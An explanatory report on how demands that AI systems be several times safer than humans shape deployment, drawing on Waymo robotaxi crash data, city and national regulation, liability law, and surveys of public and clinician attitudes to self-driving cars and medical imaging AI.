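# How demands for superhuman safety shape the pace and order of AI deployment

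## What it means to demand superhuman safety

To demand superhuman safety is to require that a machine do less harm than the people it replaces, often several times less, before it may act on its own. People make this demand most openly of self-driving cars, but also of software that reads medical scans and any other AI system that takes over work in which mistakes injure someone. Depending on how strict the standard is and who sets it, the demand can prevent deaths by keeping dangerous systems out of use, or cause deaths by keeping out systems that are already safer than people.

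Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are a well-documented case. Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet owns, publishes a running comparison between its crashes and those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver or safety operator in the vehicle. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any injury, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo calculates these figures itself from crash reports that federal rules require it to file. *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which also found that Waymo's vehicles crash less often than human-driven cars.

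In autumn 2026 the Minneapolis city council nevertheless passed rules that would have required a human safety monitor in every robotaxi. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rules, calling them a back-door ban. On October 15 the council voted 7 to 5 to override the veto (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*), but it needed nine votes (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026). In a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll cited by Rogelberg, 71% of Americans said they would be at least somewhat uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car.

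Minneapolis council members were concerned about safety, but they also wanted to protect the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). A better crash record might win over someone who fears being hit by a robotaxi, but it wouldn't help a driver who stands to lose fares. The two objections can look the same to an outsider.

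### Baseline, multiple and threshold

The *human baseline* is the rate of harm when people do the task. The *safety multiple* is that rate divided by the machine's rate, so a machine with a quarter of the human crash rate has a multiple of 4. A *safety threshold* is the multiple a machine must reach before a given person, regulator or insurer accepts it. Two people who agree on a machine's multiple for a task may still set very different thresholds.

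Companies and researchers usually report safety as a percentage reduction in crashes or other harms. The equivalent multiple is one divided by the fraction that remains. For example, 75% fewer crashes leaves 0.25 of them, which is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 times as safe.

| Reduction in crashes | Crashes left out of every 100 | Safety multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 50 | 2 |
| 75% | 25 | 4 |
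| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 |

The two scales give different impressions. Going from a multiple of 10 to a multiple of 20 sounds like a huge improvement, and it may be one for an engineer, since it requires eliminating half of the remaining crashes. But it prevents only 5 more of the original 100 crashes, while the first step, from human level to a multiple of 2, prevents 50.

Surveys add a further complication because they can measure the safety people demand on different scales. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, told respondents that a car "10% safer" than the average driver avoids 10% of the accidents such drivers have, and asked them to mark the least they would accept on a slider from 0 to 100. The first half of that slider covers cars up to twice as safe as the average driver, and the last tenth covers all cars more than ten times as safe. In a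 second survey, they asked for a percentile instead, so that 75 meant safer than 75% of drivers. Converting a percentile into a multiple requires knowing how crashes are distributed among drivers.

Waymo's unrounded figures give a multiple of about 19 for serious-injury crashes and 5.6 for crashes with any injury. The first number is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark. One more crash would have lowered the multiple to between 14 and 15, and one fewer would have raised it to 29.

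The second number is based on many more crashes but depends heavily on how the human baseline is calculated. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its robotaxis use, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. That correction is reasonable because the company must report even minor contact, while human drivers often report nothing. Without it, the multiple would fall from 5.6 to about 3.8.

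The multiple depends just as much on location. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have 0.67 and 0.56, so the human rate is about 10 times Waymo's in San Francisco and 3.5 times in Phoenix. A regulator who required a multiple of 4 would allow the cars in San Francisco but not in Phoenix, where they have slightly fewer injury crashes per mile.

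### Autonomous and supervised systems

An *autonomous system* acts without a person watching each action and ready to step in. A *supervised system* requires a person to monitor its output or driving, and that person remains responsible for it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Level 4 cars, which include robotaxis, need no driver within set areas and conditions, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

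The Minneapolis rules would have moved robotaxis from one category to the other. In the version Rogelberg describes, the monitor had to be a licensed driver with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, earning at least the minimum wage. Paying someone to sit in every car would remove most of the savings from not employing drivers, which helps explain why a Waymo manager called the proposal a "de facto ban". Because the requirement applied whatever a company's crash rate, it was in effect a safety threshold that no record could meet.

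A developer whose system is less safe than people want an autonomous machine to be can often avoid that threshold by selling much the same technology as an assistant, supervised by a driver or doctor who is answerable for the result. Safety then depends partly on how closely that person pays attention.

### Who can impose a threshold

Four parties can hold a system back, and each has a hold on a different part of its deployment.

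Users decide whether to buy or use an AI system. When some refuse, the market shrinks, but others can still use the system. Users may also judge its safety against their own baseline. As Shariff and colleagues point out, a very safe driver gains no safety from a car that is only 10% safer than the average driver. Most people believe they drive better than average, so many will demand more safety than crash statistics alone would suggest.

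Other people are exposed without having chosen it, including pedestrians, cyclists, drivers in the next lane, and patients whose hospital has bought a diagnostic program. They can't refuse to buy the product, but they can stop its deployment in a particular place through complaints, protest and elected officials. On average, other road users seem to benefit from Waymo's cars, which had 93% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than the human benchmark. But they also object to harms other than crashes. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reported that robotaxis had been making headlines for getting in the way of emergency crews. In 2025, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut put out the traffic lights. Crash rates don't count a fire engine stuck behind a stalled taxi, so a city that asks for more than a good crash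 record may be responding to a real gap in the measure.

Regulators can grant or withhold permission to operate across a whole city, state or country at once. Which regulator has that power is in dispute. San Diego's council voted unanimously in September 2026 to ask California's leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Minnesota had no state law on autonomous cars when Minneapolis took up the question. In February, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to expand automated vehicles beyond New York City.

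Courts and insurers mostly act after something has gone wrong, by imposing financial costs. Courts award damages under whatever standard of care the law sets, and insurers build the expected cost into their premiums. A service with every permit it needs and plenty of willing riders can still close because nobody will insure it at a price it can afford.

A company that wants to run robotaxis in a city has to satisfy both the regulator and the insurer before it can carry anyone, so the stricter of the two determines when it can launch. After that, the number of people who ride depends on how safe each potential user needs the cars to be.

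### Where the question comes from

The distinction between people who choose a risk and people who have it imposed on them underlies this subject. Researchers trace the question "How safe is safe enough?" to Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, his 1969 paper, argued that society had already been answering it by trial, error and correction. If so, accident records should show which risks people accept. This argument relies on *revealed preference* (what people choose when the option is real) rather than *stated preference* (what they say they would choose).

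Starr plotted the risk of death from various activities against their estimated benefit to each person. The voluntary risks were far higher than the involuntary ones, and he concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein's *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* gives skiing as an example of a voluntary risk and food preservatives as an example of an involuntary one. Starr's figure doesn't measure how much safer than a human a machine must be, but it does suggest that a pedestrian will hold a robotaxi to a stricter standard than its passenger will.

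Later analysis did not support Starr's ratio. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed the same data and found that the curve for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. The position of the natural hazards point was arbitrary because Starr had assigned those hazards no benefit. When Otway and Cohen left that point out and fitted new curves, the voluntary and involuntary lines crossed, so no single ratio separates them. Starr's estimates of benefit were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a person, but an equally defensible method gave $100 at most.

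Their broader objection was to inferring what risks people accept from past behavior at all. Accident records measure how dangerous an activity was, but people had acted on how dangerous they thought it was, often with poor information. Also, although car travel spread as driving became safer, incomes rose steeply over the same years, and many people may have started driving simply because they could now afford a car.

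Slovic and colleagues report that people, when asked directly, consistently rate the current risk of most activities as unacceptably high. This is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance. Voluntariness was also one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a 1978 questionnaire with 83 Americans recruited online. Participants who called an activity too risky stated how many times safer it would need to be. For motor vehicles, the average answer was 7.9 among people who had just rated the risks of each activity and 4.7 among those who had rated the benefits. The question covered cars in general, and in 2013 people drove nearly all of them. Some of what looks like a stricter standard for machines may therefore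 be dissatisfaction with road deaths in general. Starr's pattern was hard to find in individual answers. The averages were 12.1 and 7.1 for skiing and 1.1 and 1.4 for food preservatives, the reverse of what he would have predicted. With so few respondents, results for single activities deserve little weight. Across all 30 activities, voluntariness and control still helped explain which risks people dreaded.

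### From thresholds to deployment

An *adoption curve* plots the share of possible users or uses that have taken up a technology over time. It is typically S-shaped, because adoption is slow while only a few enthusiasts use the technology, speeds up as prices fall and people see their neighbors using it without trouble, and levels off when most of those who want it have it. Robotaxis are still near the bottom of this curve. Rogelberg reports that Waymo's driverless fleet grew from 700 vehicles in early 2025 to about 4,000 in September 2026, but autonomous vehicles made up less than 1% of the US rideshare market in 2025, and Goldman Sachs projects about 8% by 2030.

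Safety thresholds can alter that curve, most directly by delaying deployment. A stricter threshold means a longer delay, and how much longer depends on the system's *learning rate*, the speed at which its rate of harm falls with time or experience. In the meantime, people keep doing the task and causing harm at the human rate.

The demand for superhuman safety may also change the order in which sectors automate, because the required level of safety, the human baseline and the ease of keeping a human supervisor all vary with the type of work. AI could spread early in work where errors do little harm or a person can check for them, and late in work where it might prevent the most deaths.

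Finally, demands for superhuman safety affect investment in safety. A developer that cannot sell an autonomous system until it reaches a multiple of 10 has a strong reason to fund that work if the goal looks reachable. If the goal looks out of reach, the developer may settle for a supervised product or put its money into another market.

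## How much safer people say machines must be, and what they do

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports that 499 respondents in Tianjin, China, wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. The researchers calculated that multiple from respondents' judgments of whether particular levels of risk were acceptable. A press release from the Society for Risk Analysis, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), describes the respondents as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach and may not be typical of the city.

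### Working out a multiple from judgments of risk

Liu, Wang and Vincent explain the method in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* and repeat it with 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, shopping malls and bus stations and randomly assigned each person a questionnaire about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The risks of death ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

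The share of people who chose one of the last two answers fell by a roughly constant amount each time the risk rose tenfold. The researchers therefore fitted a line for each kind of car:

p = a − b log f

Here p is the share of people who accept the risk, f is its frequency, and a and b are constants estimated from the answers. Solving for f gives the risk that a chosen share of people would accept. In China, half of respondents accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human-driven cars but only 0.5 from self-driving cars, a ratio of 4.2. The researchers calculated this ratio for acceptance rates from 30% to 80% and averaged the results.

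| Kind of harm | Average ratio, China | Average ratio, South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

With this method, a modest difference in acceptance can produce a large multiple. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 percentage points for every tenfold rise in risk, and is 13 points lower for self-driving cars than for human-driven ones at any given risk. The multiple is then 10 to the power of 13/20, or about 4.5. If acceptance fell by 40 points per tenfold rise, the same gap would give a multiple of only 2.1. When people see little difference between risks of one in a million and one in 10 million, their acceptance changes less with risk, which inflates the multiple. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many people struggle with such small numbers.

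The figure of four to five is also a ratio between two acceptable risks, both far below the actual risk on the roads. China had an estimated 188 road deaths per million people a year. Cars four times as safe would still kill 47 people per million, more than 90 times what half of the Chinese respondents accepted from self-driving cars. To satisfy that half, the cars would have to be 376 times as safe as current traffic. In South Korea, they would have to be 38 times as safe to satisfy half of the respondents. The press release's claim that self-driving cars should prevent 75% to 80% of current road deaths doesn't follow from the survey.

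Liu and colleagues also tested the multiple more directly. They asked 273 South Korean students to rate, from 1 to 10, how willing they would be to ride in a taxi as safe as the average human driver. The average rating was 6.1 when the taxi had a human driver and 4.6 when it drove itself. Another 120 young South Koreans rated a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver, and their willingness was close to that for the human-driven taxi (5.6 against 6.0 after adjustment). This is consistent with a threshold of about five times, but nobody rated a taxi two or three times as safe, and people might have been just as willing to ride in that.

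### Asking for a threshold directly

Shariff and colleagues had Americans mark their own thresholds on a slider. In the first of three surveys, with 1,745 usable responses, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Even fewer accepted an equally safe human Uber or Lyft driver, whom the researchers had asked half of the sample about instead. They suggest that a few enthusiasts would ride in a self-driving car whatever its record. But when the driver avoided 75% or 90% of the average driver's accidents, significantly more people accepted a human than a machine.

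The second survey (896 people) and the third (1,925 online workers) asked for percentiles. In the third, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. Because these answers are percentiles, they can't be compared directly with the multiples from China and South Korea.

### Why people ask for more

The median respondent in the second survey claimed to be safer than 76% of US drivers. In the first survey, the median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Only half of drivers can be safer than the median, so the percentile answers show that many people overrate themselves. Some of their confidence could still be justified, because most drivers can be safer than the average if a dangerous minority causes many of the crashes.

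Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most US drivers in an online sample wanted self-driving cars to be safer than the drivers believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. Comparing the car with oneself makes sense when deciding whether to ride in one or buy one. It makes less sense when deciding whether to allow them on public roads, because even an excellent driver benefits when slightly safer cars replace average drivers.

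In the surveys by Shariff and colleagues, people who rated themselves more highly also demanded more from self-driving cars. The question format may explain some of this link, because respondents answered both questions on similar sliders, one after the other, and someone who has just set one slider to 70 may set the next one nearby. The link was much weaker in the second survey than in the first.

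An experiment in the third survey gives more reason to doubt that overconfidence causes the demand. The researchers told half the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, including as drivers. This lowered the average self-rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the level of safety they required of human drivers, but had no statistically significant effect on what they required of self-driving cars.

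**Distrust of algorithms.** *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person. It has the best support of the proposed causes, because both research teams found that people were less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human. Regression results from the second US survey suggest that it matters most among people who don't think they could outdrive the car. Among respondents who did not place themselves above the 90th percentile of drivers, the odds of accepting a driver at that level were about 5.5 times as high for a human as for a machine, compared with about 1.4 times among those who did. The first survey showed no clear pattern of this kind.

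Liu and colleagues tried to separate distrust from fear. Students in both countries reported less trust in the self-driving car and more fear of riding in it. Lower trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of the risk, while fear was the larger factor in their reluctance to ride. When the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, students trusted it as much as the human-driven taxi, but their average fear rating was still 5.4, compared with 3.5 for the human-driven taxi. A better safety record may therefore persuade people that a car is competent but leave them nervous about riding in it.

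People react especially badly when something meant to protect them causes harm, a tendency known as betrayal aversion. Shariff and colleagues cite 2003 experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which participants awarded higher punitive damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. Participants also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, although the second was safer overall. A self-driving car sold as a way to prevent crashes could provoke the same reaction when it kills someone. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, and Shariff and colleagues note that some attribute the rise partly to deaths involving Tesla and Uber vehicles. But heavy news coverage could have raised fear without any sense of betrayal, and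 none of Shariff and colleagues' three surveys tested for betrayal aversion.

Earlier research found that people were more averse to algorithms when they felt they had less control over the result. This could explain why someone would rather drive than be driven. It is a weaker explanation for the gap between human and machine drivers in these surveys, because an Uber passenger isn't driving either. But a passenger can ask a human driver to slow down, and neither team measured how much this mattered.

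Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, used a nationally representative US survey by the Pew Research Center to test whether people who worry about bad driving in their area are more favorable to AI drivers. Worry about local driving was associated with slightly more favorable ratings of AI as a driver, but also with less enthusiasm for AI in general, which lowered those ratings. The two effects nearly canceled out. Telling people how dangerous human drivers are may therefore do little to lower the level of safety they demand from machines.

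Saravanos (2026), in *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, analyzed survey answers from 18,603 drivers in 17 countries, collected by L3Pilot, an earlier European research project. The survey covered Level 3 cars, in which the driver must be ready to take over, but not how safe such a car would have to be. People intended to use one mainly if they expected it to be useful, thought people important to them would approve, and expected to enjoy it. These attitudes overlapped so much that they may partly reflect a general liking for the technology. If such approval does matter, though, people could become more willing to use these cars as others start using them, even if the cars' safety record stays the same.

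### Acceptable errors in medicine

On the first day that a Copenhagen hospital used an AI program to sort X-rays for knee osteoarthritis, the program misdiagnosed the first patient. The team had planned its introduction for almost a year and tested it against local experts, but this one mistake left them surprisingly skeptical. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, then asked radiology department staff what error rate they would accept on this task from people and from AI. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI, so the acceptable rate for people was about 1.7 times the rate for AI.

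This was an informal poll of 44 people, including secretaries, and everyone answered the question about humans first. The researchers excluded one respondent who would accept errors in 30% of cases from people and 80% from AI. Including that person lowers the multiple to about 1.4. Previous research had found error rates of 10% to 14% for human readers and 13% for the program, so human readers roughly met the standard that staff set for them, while the program made about twice as many errors as staff would allow it.

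Medical specialists tend to want AI to outperform their average colleague. Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues surveyed 632 eye doctors, skin doctors, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand for *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence in ophthalmology* (2021). For disease screening, 64% said AI would have to outperform the average specialist, and 80% said the same of software that helps a specialist make a diagnosis. The higher figure for diagnostic software is surprising, because a specialist can catch its mistakes. One possible reason is that specialists see little use for advice no better than their own judgment. Only 5% to 20% of each professional college's members completed the survey, so those with strong views on AI may be overrepresented.

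In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30% said an AI's error rate must equal that of the best-performing dermatologist.

Many patients object to AI working alone, however accurate it is. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, a survey of breast clinic patients, 66% preferred a radiologist to read their mammogram even if AI were more accurate. Of the 518 patients in *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, just 4% were comfortable with AI as the only reader, but 71% wanted it as a second reader.

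Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, measured how much accuracy would compensate for the loss of human readers. They asked 802 Australians eligible for breast screening to choose repeatedly between two imaginary programs, which differed in the role of AI, its accuracy, who owned it and how long results took. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered to the participants.

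On average, replacing one of the two human readers with AI carried a penalty of 0.300, and each additional percentage point of radiologists whom the AI outperformed offset 0.022 of it. Offsetting the loss of one reader therefore took about 14 percentage points. Replacing both readers carried a penalty of 1.153, which would take about 52 points to offset. The AI options ranged from outperforming 75% of radiologists to outperforming all of them, a difference of 25 points, so even the most accurate AI offered could not make up for having no human reader.

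These averages combine people with very different views. Accuracy mattered most to 40% of respondents, who had no significant objection to AI working alone. Another 42% were so opposed to AI working alone that none of the accuracy improvements offered could have come close to persuading them. This second group wants a person involved, so asking how many times safer the AI must be does not address their objection.

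Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, had 181 patients with eye disease rank 13 ways of checking eye scans. Error rates and the presence of a second reader mattered most, and whether the first reader was human or AI made almost no difference. Patients valued a second check by AI nearly as much as one by a human. The participants were volunteers reached through a patient charity, and about half of those who started the survey did not finish it, so this result may not hold for patients in general.

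### Do the questions create the numbers?

These survey answers may reflect the slider format more than people's own views about safety. Few people have a safety threshold in mind before a researcher asks for one, and a slider from 0 to 100 may lead them to pick a number well above the middle. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many respondents in their first survey skipped the arithmetic and treated "percent of accidents avoided" as a percentile. In the second survey, the slider asked for a percentile, but the worked examples described percentage reductions in risk, and the top end of the slider was labeled "Only if it were 100% safe".

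This is a good reason to doubt the exact figures, but it doesn't explain why people demanded more from machines. Shariff and colleagues randomly assigned people to questions about human or machine drivers and gave both groups the same slider, so any bias in the slider should have affected both. The Chinese and South Korean surveys found a gap in the same direction without using sliders.

People do not always hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about predictions of who would commit another crime, suit a job or live healthily. Some answered about algorithms and others about human experts. Respondents expected algorithms to be wrong about a quarter of the time, but were willing to accept errors in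 only 5% to 7% of cases. They were about as strict with the human experts, and the small differences varied by task and type of error.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also found this general strictness for cars, and it appears in the South Korean answers too. Half of the South Korean respondents would accept only 10 deaths per million people a year from human drivers, while the actual figure was 85. Surveys that cover only machines can't distinguish this strictness from a special standard for AI.

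### What people do when the choice is real

Road travel is the clearest case of people tolerating a risk they say is unacceptable. Their answers may still be sincere, because they may have no other way to get to work. A passenger who can choose between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi has more freedom, so that choice is better evidence of the standard they apply to machines.

Pearce and colleagues used participants' stated choices to predict that people would be 22% less likely to attend breast screening if Australia introduced AI at current levels of accuracy than if it waited until AI outperformed all radiologists. Yet they report that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening. Women who join a trial may be more open to AI than others, and a trial in which AI supports radiologists can't show how people would react if it replaced them.

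Robotaxi services still have a small share of the rideshare market, so they can keep their cars busy with the least demanding riders even if everyone else's safety threshold is as high as the surveys suggest. In the second survey by Shariff and colleagues, 19 of the 449 people asked about self-driving cars, or about 4%, said they would ride in one that ranked among the very worst drivers.

The price passengers pay is also hard to interpret. Someone who pays extra for a robotaxi may value privacy or novelty and care little about crash rates, and someone who takes one because it's cheaper may still worry about its safety.

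Self-selection also complicates comparisons between people who have and haven't ridden in a robotaxi, since those already comfortable with the idea are more likely to try it. Shariff and colleagues mention many anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in, and sometimes became too trusting. If that is common, self-selection can't be the whole explanation, because the same person's attitude changes. Testing this properly would mean offering rides to randomly chosen people and questioning people before and after. Experience with simpler technology seems to matter little. Saravanos found that drivers who had used more driver-assistance features were only slightly more likely to intend to use a Level 3 car.

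As robotaxis win a larger share of trips, their riders will have to include people with stricter safety thresholds. Growth in a city that already has plenty of robotaxis will therefore be better evidence of people's willingness to ride than the first full robotaxis were. National market share is a poor guide to how many people refuse to ride, because people can only turn down a robotaxi where one is available.

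## How the demand becomes a condition on deployment

A robotaxi company can fill its first cars with people who would ride at almost any level of safety, but it can't choose its regulator. But none of the main legal standards for self-driving cars in Britain, Germany, the European Union, the United Nations or the United States requires a car to be several times as safe as a human driver. Most require it to be as safe or slightly safer. Companies face stricter demands from juries, insurers, officials who can withdraw permits and, in medicine, hospitals.

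### What the law requires

| Rules | Safety required | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | At least that of careful and competent human drivers | Act passed in 2024, detailed principles still in draft |
| German ethics commission | Less harm than human driving | Advice from 2017, not binding |
| EU type approval | No more risk than a comparable human-driven vehicle | In force since 2022, with a cap on numbers |
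| UN Regulation 185 | At least that of a competent and careful human driver | Not yet in force |
| United States | No federal multiple | States set their own permit rules |

Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Authorized vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and must make British roads safer overall. The average driver's crash rate reflects people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a careful and competent driver is safer than average, though nobody has established by how much. If such drivers had half the average crash rate, a car that matched them would have a safety multiple of 2.

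Public opinion influenced this standard. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants broadly accepted the benchmark once they understood that it was higher than average driving. But when they discussed particular road incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them, which would mean that almost any crash showed that a car had failed to meet the standard.

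The government nevertheless proposed parity in June 2026. Its consultation paper, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way, and that adding one to the international rules would delay deployment and its safety benefits. It proposes to judge cars by how they drive, such as how they anticipate hazards and treat other road users, assuming that cars that drive like careful people will crash as rarely. An examiner could therefore approve a car without calculating how many times safer it is than a human driver.

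The consultation closed in September. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, still described the principles as a draft two days after members of Parliament debated driverless vehicles on November 25. The government plans to have the necessary secondary legislation by the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*. Some parts of the act are already in effect, and these provide a legal basis for taxi and bus services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

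The German transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving wrote in 2017 that the state should license these systems only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers. A system 1.1 times as safe as a human driver would satisfy that rule. The commission added that unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep automated cars off the road if they reduce harm overall. Germany's 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas under remote technical supervision, and it also does not specify how many times safer than human drivers they must be.

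A vehicle model must pass type approval before manufacturers can sell it in the EU. For this approval, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) rules out "unreasonable risk", defined as more overall risk than a human-driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, based on current accident data. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, that is one death per 300 million miles. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that their vehicles add no risk.

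Some maneuvers in the EU rules require more than human ability. When another road user cuts in at a closing speed of 50 km/h, an automated car without standing or unbelted passengers must avoid a collision if it has more than 1.41 seconds to do so. The Commission assumes the system will start braking within 0.1 seconds. Elsewhere in the rules, it allows 1.5 seconds for an approaching driver to react to an automated car turning into the road. A driver who took that long to react to the cut-in could hit the other vehicle before braking. Alert drivers often react faster than that, but not within 0.1 seconds.

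The strictest wording applies to self-parking cars, which may not exceed 30 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires them to avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path. It also lifts a cap of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of fully automated vehicle, starting with self-parking cars. Robotaxis remain under the cap regardless of their safety record.

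The UN rules would spread the British standard much further. UN News (2026) reported in June that China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States supported them. It said they would take effect in about a month, but in a formal notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them do. GlobalAutoRegs' draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they have applied it. Two companies could therefore meet the same legal standard with different human baselines.

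In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, but it does not test whether a car drives better than a person before the car goes into service. States decide whether driverless cars need a permit, and some require little more than insurance and registration.

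### How one incident can stop a service

California requires robotaxi companies to hold permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission. In August 2026, the commission allowed Waymo to expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). But the Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit immediately if it decides that the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public. It did this in 2023 to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit first.

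Suspending a robotaxi service over a single crash makes more sense if the crash reveals a fault in software that every car shares. Suspending a bad driver's license takes the person at fault off the road, but other cars in a robotaxi fleet could repeat the same mistake. Without a shared fault, the suspension can look irrational, because one crash is weak evidence of a fleet's average crash rate. A regulator may also suspend a service because it no longer trusts the company's reports, and a good crash record doesn't resolve that concern if the company supplied the data.

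A regulator who reacts to every serious crash is in effect requiring a lower crash rate per mile as a fleet drives more miles. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death in 271.3 million miles, whoever was at fault. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles a year in one state would have a 42% chance of at least one such crash in a year. Doubling the fleet would raise the chance to 67%, even though each car was as safe as before. To bring it back to 42%, the company would have to halve its crash rate.

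Local permits can also depend on more than crashes. In London, a taxi-style service will need consent from Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats road danger as one criterion for consent, alongside congestion, accessibility, passenger safeguarding and access for emergency services. In *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026), Wolmar objects that central government is nevertheless setting the timetable, and supports the committee's call for more local accountability.

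### Blame, lawsuits and insurance

Product liability law in Europe and the United States makes producers pay for harm caused by defective products. Courts must decide what counts as a defect in a machine that will sometimes crash however well its makers design it. If they treat every crash it causes as proof of a defect, the law comes close to strict liability, under which the producer pays even if it was careful. If they tolerate some rate of failure, the law works more like a negligence standard, under which the producer pays only if it was careless.

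Jurors may blame a self-driving car even when another driver caused the crash. De Freitas, Zhou, Atzei and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on such crashes with 5,468 people in *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability*. Participants considered the maker of a blameless self-driving car more liable than a blameless human driver or the maker of that driver's car. The self-driving car attracted their attention, and they were more likely to imagine ways it could have avoided the crash.

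People can be more lenient toward a machine when a human shares control. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on whichever had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. This gives companies another reason to sell supervised systems, but it doesn't fully protect them. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

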